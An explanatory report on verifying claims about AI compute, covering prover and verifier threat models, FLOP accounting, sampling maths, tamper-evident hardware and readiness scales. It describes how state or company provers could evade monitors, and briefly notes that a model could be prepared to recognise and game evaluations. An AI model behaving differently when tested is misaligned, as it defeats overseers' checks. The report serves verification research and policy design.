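# Verifying claims about AI compute: mechanisms, threat models and readiness levels

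## What has to be verified, and why it is hard

Verifying AI compute means checking what a company or state has said about its AI chips. For example, a developer may tell a regulator that it trained a model with less computation than a legal limit, or a government may promise a rival that a data centre runs only approved models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the two parties the prover and the verifier, terms taken from computer security. The prover owns or runs the chips and makes the claim, and the verifier, which may be a regulator, a customer, a treaty body or a rival state, checks it. Proposed methods range from designs on paper to products on sale. How well any of them works depends partly on how far the prover would go to deceive the verifier, which could be anything from slightly misreporting a number to spending heavily on deception.

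### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that does a great many multiplications and additions at once. Developers connect thousands of these chips into a cluster with network links fast enough for the chips to share one job. A data centre houses one or more clusters. "Compute" means both the work the chips do and the capacity to do it.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the very long list of numbers that make it up, batch after batch until the model predicts its training data well. Inference is the use of the model afterwards, when the weights stay fixed and chips compute a reply to each request. The line between the two has blurred because developers now let a model produce attempts at a problem, grade the attempts and train on the results, so a good part of a training run can consist of inference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025),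 a study for the European Commission's research centre, counts this among the developments that make the phases of a model's life hard to separate.

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. One way to count a training run starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one. The factor of six comes from the operations the chips do for each token and each weight: about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the weight should change. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and training runs, lists the same figure. The other way to count is to multiply the number of chips by the operations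 per second that each sustains and by the seconds they ran. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 16,000 chips would need about ten weeks for a run of that size.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the usual case for governing AI through its chips. Large clusters are detectable because they fill buildings and draw power on an industrial scale. Chips are excludable, meaning that a seller or government can keep them from someone, which is impossible with a published algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, in chips and in FLOP. Baker and colleagues consider the alternatives worse, because electricity has too many other uses to be a good indicator of AI activity, and data and algorithms take up so little space that an inspector would struggle to find them.

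Proponents mostly concede that the case has limits. FLOP is only a proxy for what a model can do, and Erben and colleagues think the link between capability and the compute used in the main training phase has weakened. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute each year, and the supply of compute is also growing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of newly sold AI computing capacity at nine months. Baker and colleagues accept that no system of checks can hold back a given capability permanently. They aim to cover only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and largely exclude small models and small deployments.

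### The claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), an early paper in the field, argued that outsiders could not hold AI developers to their stated principles unless developers made claims that others could check. It proposed institutional, software and hardware mechanisms for making such claims checkable. People now mainly discuss six kinds of claims about compute.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a false claim would hide |
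|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | "These 8,000 chips are in the data centre named on the export licence." | Resale or transfer to a barred buyer |
| How much compute a run used | "Training this model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP." | A run above a legal threshold |
| Training or inference | "In March this cluster only answered users' requests." | A secret training run |
| Which model was served | "Every reply came from the version the regulator approved." | An untested or altered model |
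| Which code and data were used | "Training followed the agreed code and used no pathogen sequences." | Forbidden methods or data |
| Which evaluation was passed | "This model scored below the agreed limit on a test of weapons knowledge." | A result from some other, tamer model |

Location already matters because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which is suggestive but not proof. Some chip owners have begun to offer assurances voluntarily. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that buys American chips, announced in February 2026 that it planned to build an assurance framework for them. A US official described the plan as cryptographic tracking plus checks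 on end users (Combs, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*, 2026).

The claims also depend on one another. Passing an evaluation means little unless the tested model is the one deployed. Baker and colleagues conclude that much of the work is the same whatever the rule: the verifier must establish which models, data and code the chips actually used, then run the test the rule requires. Testing the public product cannot replace this work, because a public interface does not reveal internal or military deployments, and a dishonest prover may recognise the test and respond to it differently than to ordinary use.

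### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task in two. The verifier has to establish that the declared uses of compute are as the prover describes them and comply with the rules. It also has to establish that no large use is missing from the declarations. If both hold, every large use complies. Erben and colleagues, writing about EU law, arrive at the same pair of worries: a company may under-report a training run, or fail to report it at all. (The overlap is not quite independent, since Lennart Heim is an author of both works.)

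A declaration can be false, or it can be true and reveal a violation, as when a prover lists forbidden biological data and hopes that nobody checks. So the verifier has to confirm that the declared work produced the declared model or outputs, and then examine the model, data and code against the rule. Undeclared work may run in a data centre the verifier knows about, during hours that the prover reported as idle or as used for something else, or it may run on chips the verifier doesn't know about.

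A cheat needs only one gap in verification and will choose the one where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues therefore rate a whole system by its weakest part. Even a small gap can hide a large training run. According to Lee (2025), the largest data center at the end of 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a secret run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 2% of that site's monthly capacity, and accounting with a 5% margin of error could miss it. Watching only the best-known developers would not be enough either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

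Ruling out undeclared use is harder than checking declared work, and not every verifier needs to do it. A customer who wants to know which model answered a query only needs a check on declared work, while a treaty partner who wants to know that no forbidden training took place anywhere needs both.

### Evidence without disclosure

The simplest way to check a declaration would be to give the verifier everything, including the weights, training data, code, usage logs and intermediate results of the computation, but few provers would agree to that. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, the code reveals methods that competitors would pay for, and the logs contain customers' conversations. The stakes are higher between states, and Baker and colleagues note that arms control has long depended on inspection methods that do not leak military secrets. The verifier also has to keep its test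 questions secret, because a prover that sees them in advance can prepare the model for them. Many designs therefore use a sealed computation that takes in a lot of information and releases very little, ideally only "pass" or "fail".

The designs draw on a few tools from cryptography and computer security. The most basic is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

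A developer can use a hash to commit to a figure without revealing it. Suppose a developer records in March that a run used 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It adds a long random number to the record, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Without the random number, anyone could discover the figure by hashing every plausible value until one matched. In September, the developer shows an inspector the record and the random number, and the inspector hashes them again and compares the result with the published hash. If the developer has changed a digit since March, the hashes will differ. The commitment therefore prevents the developer from making an undetected change to the figure after learning what the inspector will look at, but it does not show that the figure was true in March.

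Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about the software it is running. In a typical design, the manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. The verifier can trust the statement only if the key stays secret, but the chip is in the prover's own building, where the prover could try to extract the key.

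A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A developer could prove that the weights behind a published commitment produce a certain answer to a certain question, while keeping the weights secret. The verifier then doesn't need to trust the chip. However, producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer.

These tools apply mostly to compute that the prover has declared. A chip in a hidden building gives the verifier no signed records, so the verifier needs satellite images, power records, sales data or informants to find it. This is one reason Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, some inside the chips, some attached to them and some that rely on people.

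### The rules in late 2026

So far, legislators have mainly asked companies for reports. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company that provides the model checks its own model against the higher threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The notice contains the company's own estimate of its compute and the method behind it, according to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

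The Commission can designate a model that nobody reported to it, and since 2 August 2026 its AI Office can demand technical documentation, run evaluations and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes. But documents and model tests reveal little about what the chips did. A regulator can compare a company's hardware-based figure with its model-based one, which Erben and colleagues consider easy to put into practice, though they concede it would not detect fraud. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and a company that invented consistent inputs would pass. To verify compute directly, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware. Cloud companies could supply independent records, but about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers belong to the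 same company as their cloud supplier.

Epoch AI's list of models at or above the threshold, with entries up to about mid-2025, indicates how far outsiders get without such access. The list has 33 models, and Epoch rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. It could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, where a disagreement by a factor of two decides whether the legal presumption applies. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of further models would probably pass it within months.

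President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a federal threshold by requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also required companies to report very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill summarised by Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would require developers to send confidential risk reports to the Department of Commerce and disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Like the reports required by the order, these would be the prover's statements about itself.

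Pressure for something stronger has come from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The 29 July copy had 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The statement does not mention verification. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made that connection by including verification technology among seven areas for policy, although they were unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm.

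VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that US–China talks concerned warnings about safety problems and shared methods of testing models. In September the two sides had discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents, but it was not yet operational. Meanwhile, engineers are building verification tools without a specification. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, which has a stake because it makes verification hardware, asks governments and AI companies to say which claims they most want checked, because some of the tools under development can check only one claim.

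## Who might cheat: semi-trusted and adversarial provers

The value of a check depends on who the prover is. A seal on a server cabinet is decent evidence when the prover is a company that fears a fine, but weak evidence when it is a government that runs its own chip laboratories. Anyone who proposes a verification method therefore has to state a threat model, which describes what a cheating prover can do, what it wants and which parts of the system it cannot tamper with.

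### Four kinds of prover

| Prover | What it may do | What restrains it | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless but honest | Lose logs, count a restarted run twice, use the wrong formula | It has no wish to cheat; clear rules and a second count catch its errors | Most declared claims, from the prover's own records |
| Semi-trusted company | Edit logs, under-report, split a run between cloud suppliers, at worst alter firmware | Fines, lawsuits, lost customers, staff who talk | Declared claims, where an outsider holds matching records or the chip signs them |
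| Covert adversary | All of the above, and open the hardware, if it expects to leave no trace | The likelihood and cost of detection | Declared claims, by surprise sampling; undeclared use only if the verifier also tracks chips |
| State in control of its industry | Also corrupt the supply chain, silence staff and rehearse attacks on copies of the equipment | The other side's response to a violation it can prove | For now, mainly the number and location of declared chips, through inspectors on site |

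Evidence about a cooperative prover does not carry over to a dishonest one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes classifiers that recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on training jobs disguised as something else.

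A semi-trusted company can cheat substantially without tampering with the hardware. Ansari cites a RAND model in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model that used 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, is split into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP, any of which might fall below a reporting limit. Ansari expects commercial cheaters to target software and firmware, the low-level code that starts and controls a chip. Signed firmware and start-up checks on Nvidia's H100 chip already block some of these attacks, but Nvidia designed them to isolate cloud customers from one another, and they offer little protection against an owner who attacks the chip physically.

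In the most adversarial case, the prover may be a whole country. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes a government that colludes with all its domestic companies and has some of the best hackers in the world. A cloud supplier's records, which are useful against a single company, would then come from a colluding party. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that such a state possesses the chips and may spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. Scher and Thiergart warn against treating today's commercial habits as physical limits, since a company may avoid a method only because it costs more. They aim to raise the cost of a violation by orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden training run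 take more than 100 times as long.

Scher and Thiergart rely heavily on physical access against this opponent. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras without waiting for new technology, if governments let them in. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could also start early, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

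A state may also stop hiding and expel the inspectors, after which verification can reveal little more. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The other parties then have to decide how to respond.

### Different words for the same opponents

Researchers classify these opponents by conduct, identity or resources. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), focuses on conduct and considers minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Ansari uses identity to separate commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. RAND classifies opponents by resources, using five levels of "operational capacity" that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in 2024 for thieves of model weights. *Securing AI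 Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of research methods.

| RAND level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
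| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The labels do not correspond one to one. A major power that has signed a treaty and wants to break it in secret is covertly adversarial for CNAS, a nation state for Ansari and OC4 or OC5 for RAND. If it renounces the treaty, only the CNAS label changes. RAND's levels also describe outsiders trying to break in, whereas a prover already has access to its own chips. A company with ten good engineers has an OC3 workforce, but those engineers can work on the chips undisturbed for months, while an OC3 attacker would first have to reach them. Scher and Thiergart add physical access when they use OC5 in their own threat model.

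Cryptographers call a party "malicious" if it may depart from the procedure in any way, and "semi-honest" if it follows the procedure but tries to learn as much as it can from what it receives. *PAC to the Future* (2026), a paper on proofs about private computations, assumes a malicious prover and a semi-honest verifier. A semi-honest party never falsifies anything, so the term does not describe a semi-trusted company that misreports its figures.

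*Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes a malicious trainer who controls the training script, data, memory and storage, and who may collude with the program that writes the proof. But it limits the trainer to the powers of an ordinary user of the machine, so its threat model excludes a prover that opens the chip. The design also trusts the verifier with the AI model's complete starting state, which a rival government would be unlikely to receive.

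### Deterring a covert adversary

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010), the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied an opponent who will cheat in any way available unless detection is too likely. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) adopts this opponent as the threat model for agreements between rival nations. Cankaya gives the condition for deterrence as:

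probability of detection × cost of exposure > expected gain

Suppose a secret training run would be worth $2 billion to a company, and exposure would cost it $5 billion in fines and lost access to chips. If the company would keep the $2 billion after exposure, the verifier needs a better than 40% chance of detecting the run to deter the company. If the verifier can stop the run in time, the company loses the $2 billion as well, and a chance of about 29% is enough.

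Even certain detection does not deter cheating if the cheat keeps the gain and the gain outweighs the harm from being exposed. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy outlet, considers this possibility for AI. If a large enough lead gave a country a lasting and decisive advantage, that country would have little reason to accept monitoring at all. The article therefore limits its analysis to a world where both sides expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to last.

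Cankaya argues that an attacker's need to stay covert greatly helps the defender, because the attacker has to get past every layer of detection on every attempt instead of trying openly until something works. Cankaya acknowledges a weakness in this argument, which is that a state can build a replica of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret. It might fail hundreds of times on the replica before its first attempt on the real system. But it would still have to defeat all the layers at once, and the replica would have to match the real installation, including the guards.

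### How many records to inspect

A verifier does not have to inspect everything to make detection likely. If a fraction f of the records contains a violation and the verifier inspects n records at random, the probability of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of records are in violation, a random sample of n records contains no violations with probability (1 − f)^n. With 1% of records in violation, the chance that 300 samples include at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With 0.1% in violation, the verifier needs about 3,000 samples for the same chance. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes 3/f samples. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 samples give about the same confidence for a million records as for a billion.

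A secret run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 2% of the largest data centre's monthly compute. If the run is somewhere in the records and every record covers the same amount of compute, a sample of 150 records has a 95% chance of including part of it. The records must cover equal amounts because a prover could otherwise pack the run into a few very large ones.

Small violations take more work to find. Cankaya's hardest case is a prover that uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose. If one reply in a million is forbidden, the verifier needs about three million samples. Cankaya's standard is that evasion should be either very likely to be detected or too small to matter, and what counts as too small depends on the rule. A few stray replies are tolerable under a limit on training but might not be under a ban on helping to design weapons.

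The formula holds only if the prover cannot predict which days will be sampled and commits to its records before the verifier draws the sample. A prover that could predict the sample could prepare those days in advance.

The inspector also has to recognise violations when they see them. If an inspector independently misses half of them, f is effectively halved, and 300 samples find a 1% violation with a probability of only 78%. The verifier can make up for this by taking twice as many samples. But if the prover disguises every violation in the same way, and there is an even chance that the disguise works every time, the probability of detection never rises above 50%, however many records the verifier opens. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved research problem.

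Finally, the formula assumes that the records are complete. Undeclared compute violates this assumption, because a run missing from the records adds nothing to f. If f is zero, the formula gives zero for every n, and a verifier could inspect every record and find nothing wrong.

To rule out missing records, the verifier needs to know how many chips there are and how much work each could have done in the period being checked. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, while a hidden cluster is hard to distinguish from other computers at a distance. At a known site, the prover would show that the declared work leaves too few spare chip-hours for a violation.

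That accounting depends on the prover having done the work it declared. In the threat model of *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the verifier reads a data centre's total power draw, while the prover controls the workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states of the machines. The model assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared computation took place. If the prover declared work it never did, it could use the power for something else, unless re-runs or proofs exposed the false declaration.

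### The verifier as a spy

The prover also has reasons to distrust the verifier. In Cankaya's worst case, each side has the resources of a government acting with its companies, and the verifier wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. Any device the verifier installs could be used for spying, and any inspector could be an intelligence officer.

Nuclear negotiators faced this problem in 1963, as War on the Rocks recounts. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban needed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Each inspection would have provided reassurance but also an opportunity for espionage. The two sides never agreed on a number (they had other differences too), and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

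The article argues that AI makes this trade-off worse because each improvement in verification can create a new problem. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask about chip numbers, network connections and utilisation. The answers would also show how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and which sites do national-security work. Even summary reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring data. Restricting the reports to prevent this leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access.

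The proposed remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitored side should be able to confirm for itself what the other side collected, kept and passed on. One attempt at this, Cankaya's design, uses sealed computations that release only hashes and short verdicts. A rough calculation supports the approach for model weights. A million pass-or-fail verdicts a day carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The weights of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so smuggling them out through the verdicts would take more than 17,000 years.

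Research methods are easier to leak than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique. A channel with far too little bandwidth to leak weights may still leak the idea behind them. The objection in War on the Rocks is therefore weak for weights but considerably stronger for methods and military secrets. According to the article, it is unproven that anyone can build a sufficiently filtered system against a hostile state.

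Other threat models fall between full trust and this worst case. A domestic regulator is unlikely to steal weights for a competitor, but it might leak them or misuse its access. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraints could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. Their proposed safeguards include limiting checks to large-scale compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

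### Fault or fraud

A failed check shows only that two results differ. A hash may fail to match because the prover falsified a record, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory or because the verifier's software mishandled an unusual case. Ordinary AI computations can also give slightly different results from one run to the next. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the attribution problem. Deterrence weakens if the prover can always blame a malfunction, but if the verifier treats every bug as a breach, false accusations soon cause the agreement to collapse.

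Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, and at that scale even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose the verifier makes one million checks a day and honest work fails one check in 10,000. Honest work then sets off about 100 alarms a day. If one in a million checks involves a real violation and the verifier never misses one, there will be one true alarm a day, so about 99% of all alarms will be false.

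Repeating each failed check helps if the faults are random. An honest computation would fail twice in a row once in 100 million times, or once every 100 days, while a falsified record would fail every time. Repetition does not help with a bug that always gives the wrong result for the same kind of workload.

The verifier can also watch the daily total of mismatches. If random faults cause an average of 100 a day, the total will mostly stay between 80 and 120, and a run of days at 140 would point to something other than chance. A prover could hide one bad record a day among the faults, but not 40. A dishonest prover therefore has a reason to appear unreliable from the start. If its machines produced 1,000 mismatches a day during the trial period, 40 more would be hard to notice. Cankaya wants a testing phase to establish the normal causes of false alarms. The verifier would need to run part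 of that phase on machines the prover does not control.

Attribution also affects deterrence. Consider again the company with $2 billion to gain and $5 billion to lose, facing a verifier with a 95% chance of detecting its violation. If the company can pass off nine in ten detected violations as faults, its chance of punishment falls to 9.5%. The expected penalty is then $475 million, which is less than the $2 billion gain, so cheating is profitable.

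Cankaya proposes a procedure, agreed in advance, in which the prover discloses more and more until the parties can settle whether an alarm was caused by error or malice. But each step reveals more of the prover's secrets, so a verifier that wanted to spy would welcome frequent alarms. The working paper leaves open how to design a procedure that both sides would accept.

### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

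Designers also disagree about how well the hardware must resist tampering by its owner. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes tamper evidence, where an inspector can see afterwards that someone has interfered with a chip, from tamper responsiveness, where interference triggers a response such as erasing secret keys or destroying the chip. Tamper-proof hardware would have to prevent interference altogether.

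Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for treaties. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter it, but they would have to do this one chip at a time, which Ansari considers economically implausible for thousands of chips. Hardware therefore needs to make cheating cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, and to ensure that attacks by states leave traces. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to detect diversion of material rather than make it physically impossible. Ansari recognises that the argument is weakest against a corrupted supply chain, because a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacturing spreads to every chip in a production run and no seal will reveal it.

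CNAS treats tamper evidence and tamper-proofing as successive stages. Tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and later generations of chips could move towards tamper-proofing to reduce the number of visits needed. In 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

Engineers have not yet shown that either standard holds up against a strong attacker. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* explains that a sealed enclosure around an AI chip has to let out heat and let through very fast data connections, and describes the evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice as limited. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for authorisation, so that security does not depend on one protected component.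 Ansari doubts that blocks of about 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against an attacker with laboratory equipment.

Cankaya does not expect full assurance against a highly capable state soon, if ever, partly because outsiders don't know what it can do. Against such a state, seals are an extra layer, and the main protection is continuous monitoring of the equipment by cameras, sensors and guards.

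Much of this dispute depends on whether anyone will inspect the hardware, and how soon. If a chip is smuggled into a country that admits no inspectors, nobody may ever see the evidence of tampering, so export controls need hardware that resists attack or disables itself. Tamper evidence is much more useful under a treaty with inspections, but inspectors may still come too late. A run the size of Llama 3.1 takes about ten weeks on 16,000 chips, so an inspector who visits twice a year might find the broken seal after the model is finished. Scher and Thiergart say that tamper-evident chips need to be paired with enforcement, since the evidence does not prevent anything by itself.

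### Attackers with capable AI

RAND measures attackers in people, months and dollars, and AI systems change how much an attacker can do with those resources. If AI agents can do much of the work of security specialists, a group with an OC3 budget may manage attacks that used to require OC4. The change will probably come fastest in software, where an agent can search for flaws around the clock. Opening a chip still takes laboratory equipment and time alone with the hardware, but a well-funded prover has both. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes robust tamper protection as essential, potentially even against attackers with the resources of a state.

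Faster attacks on software favour defences that rely on simple devices and physical custody over those that need large amounts of flawless code. Cankaya's design follows this logic by keeping its most security-critical components very small. Scher and Thiergart raise the longer-term concern that highly capable AI might help a state find other ways to produce chips, which tracking existing factories would miss.

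Verifiers will have the same tools and can use them to screen records and to attack their own systems before an opponent does. But the same analysis that finds hidden training runs can also extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance data, including data collected years earlier. War on the Rocks concludes that a state must consider what a rival might infer from stored records with future AI, so the rules for deleting those records are part of the security design.

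## How readiness is graded

A government that wants to check another country's AI chips needs to know which methods it could install this year and which are still only proposals. Researchers use readiness levels to grade how far a technology has come from an idea to proven use. The best-known scale comes from NASA, the US space agency. Some of the grades for AI verification draw on it but require less evidence.

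### NASA's nine levels

NASA introduced technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1980s to compare the maturity of very different technologies. The scale had seven levels until a 1995 white paper extended it to nine, according to the National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels*. The table below shortens the definitions in the National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* and applies them to an imaginary device that monitors a data centre's power draw for signs of undeclared training.

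| Level | NASA's definition, shortened | What it would mean for the power monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported basic principles | Measurements show that training and inference draw power differently |
| 2 | They have formulated a concept or application | A paper proposes using a meter to spot training |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments prove the critical function | A program separates recorded power traces from a few chips |
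| 4 | A component works in a laboratory | A working monitor classifies live jobs on a laboratory server |
| 5 | A component works in a relevant environment | The monitor copes with a realistic mix of jobs, some of them disguised |
| 6 | A prototype system works in a relevant environment | Meters, data links and software together catch disguised training in a test data centre |
| 7 | A prototype system works in the operational environment | The prototype runs in a commercial data centre |
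| 8 | Tests qualify the finished system | The final version passes the acceptance tests that both sides agreed |
| 9 | The system succeeds in actual operations | Inspectors use it to check a real agreement, and it works |

A technology moves up a level when its developers document a specific result. Leaving level 1 requires a peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*. For leaving level 4, ENCQOR's *Technology Readiness Level Definitions* (2018), a Canadian 5G programme's copy of NASA's criteria, requires test results that agree with the developers' predictions and a written definition of the relevant environment. By level 8, developers need debugged software, finished training and maintenance manuals, and tests that verify the predictions, according to the National Research Council's *A Constrained Space Exploration Technology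 Program* (2008).

The "relevant environment" is the difficult part for AI verification. For a spacecraft component it means conditions such as vacuum, radiation and vibration, but for a device that checks a dishonest prover it has to include someone trying to defeat the device. Network taps, which copy or hash the data passing along a cable, are one example. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that the underlying technology already exists in commodity hardware, but still lists security, system integration and light loss in the optical fibres as open questions for verification. So a tap could be at level 9 as office equipment and at level 3 or 4 as a source of evidence about a rival state.

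Hardware for zero-knowledge proofs has a similar gap. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviewed 20 representative designs for speeding up these proofs. Only three came with a test on a machine learning model or circuit, and all three tests used convolutional networks, an older type of model used mainly for images. There is therefore little evidence that most of the designs would work well for AI verification, even if they perform well on other proofs.

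Even the definitions of the numbered levels are not fully standard. GAO, which audits US federal spending, notes in *Technology Readiness Levels* that some organisations tailor them to their own products. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) reprints a version in which level 5 is validation at laboratory scale. NASA's level 5 requires validation in a relevant environment, so "TRL 5" is a weaker standard in the nuclear report.

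### Four scales for AI verification

Researchers have published at least four sets of grades for AI verification mechanisms. The upper rows of this table define the grades, and the lower rows list each set's grades for four mechanisms.

| | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* | Ansari, April 2026 | Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, September |
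|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most ready | High: no major technological hurdle that the authors know of | High: no technological hurdle | Currently deployable: functional prototypes or production systems exist (TRL 7–9) | Currently deployable: a major provider has the commercial technical basis in production |
| Second | Medium: needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year | Medium: significant effort needed for real-world use | Near-term: needs engineering but no fundamental research (TRL 4–6) | Near-term: the technical basis exists but needs integration or scaling up, roughly 2–3 years |
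| Third | – | – | Requires R&D: plausible, but no working prototype (TRL 2–3) | Requires R&D: key components are missing, roughly 5–10 years |
| Least ready | Low: a very difficult technical project, or politically intractable | Low: not even a functional prototype, and important aspects still undefined | Speculative: a concept with no clear path to implementation (TRL 1) | Speculative: an academic concept that nobody has put into production |
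| Classifying workloads from outside measurements | High, under 2 years, if inspectors first get temporary access to code | High, within a broader category of data-centre controls | Deployable with cooperative providers, near-term against evasion | Near-term, for a different method that uses a model's internal activity logs |
| Locating a chip by timing its replies to distant servers | High, 2–4 years | Low | Near-term in software, requires R&D if built into tamper-resistant hardware | Not rated |
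| Trusted execution environment (an isolated part of a chip that can attest to what it ran) | Medium, 1–4 years | Low, within a broader category of hardware monitoring | Requires R&D | Near-term |
| Inspectors visiting data centres | Could start immediately | High | Deployable | Not rated |

Scher and Thiergart include both design and implementation in their time estimates. They assume worldwide political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they call very optimistic. Someone who sees only their grade of "low" can't tell whether the mechanism needs better engineering or the governments concerned need to change their minds.

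Ansari's April paper covers 20 hardware mechanisms and is the only one of the four that maps its grades to TRLs. Each grade reflects the most advanced publicly documented version of a mechanism, and where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The mapping is looser than NASA's scale, because a functional prototype can be enough for Ansari's top grade, whereas NASA's level 7 requires the prototype to have worked in its operational environment.

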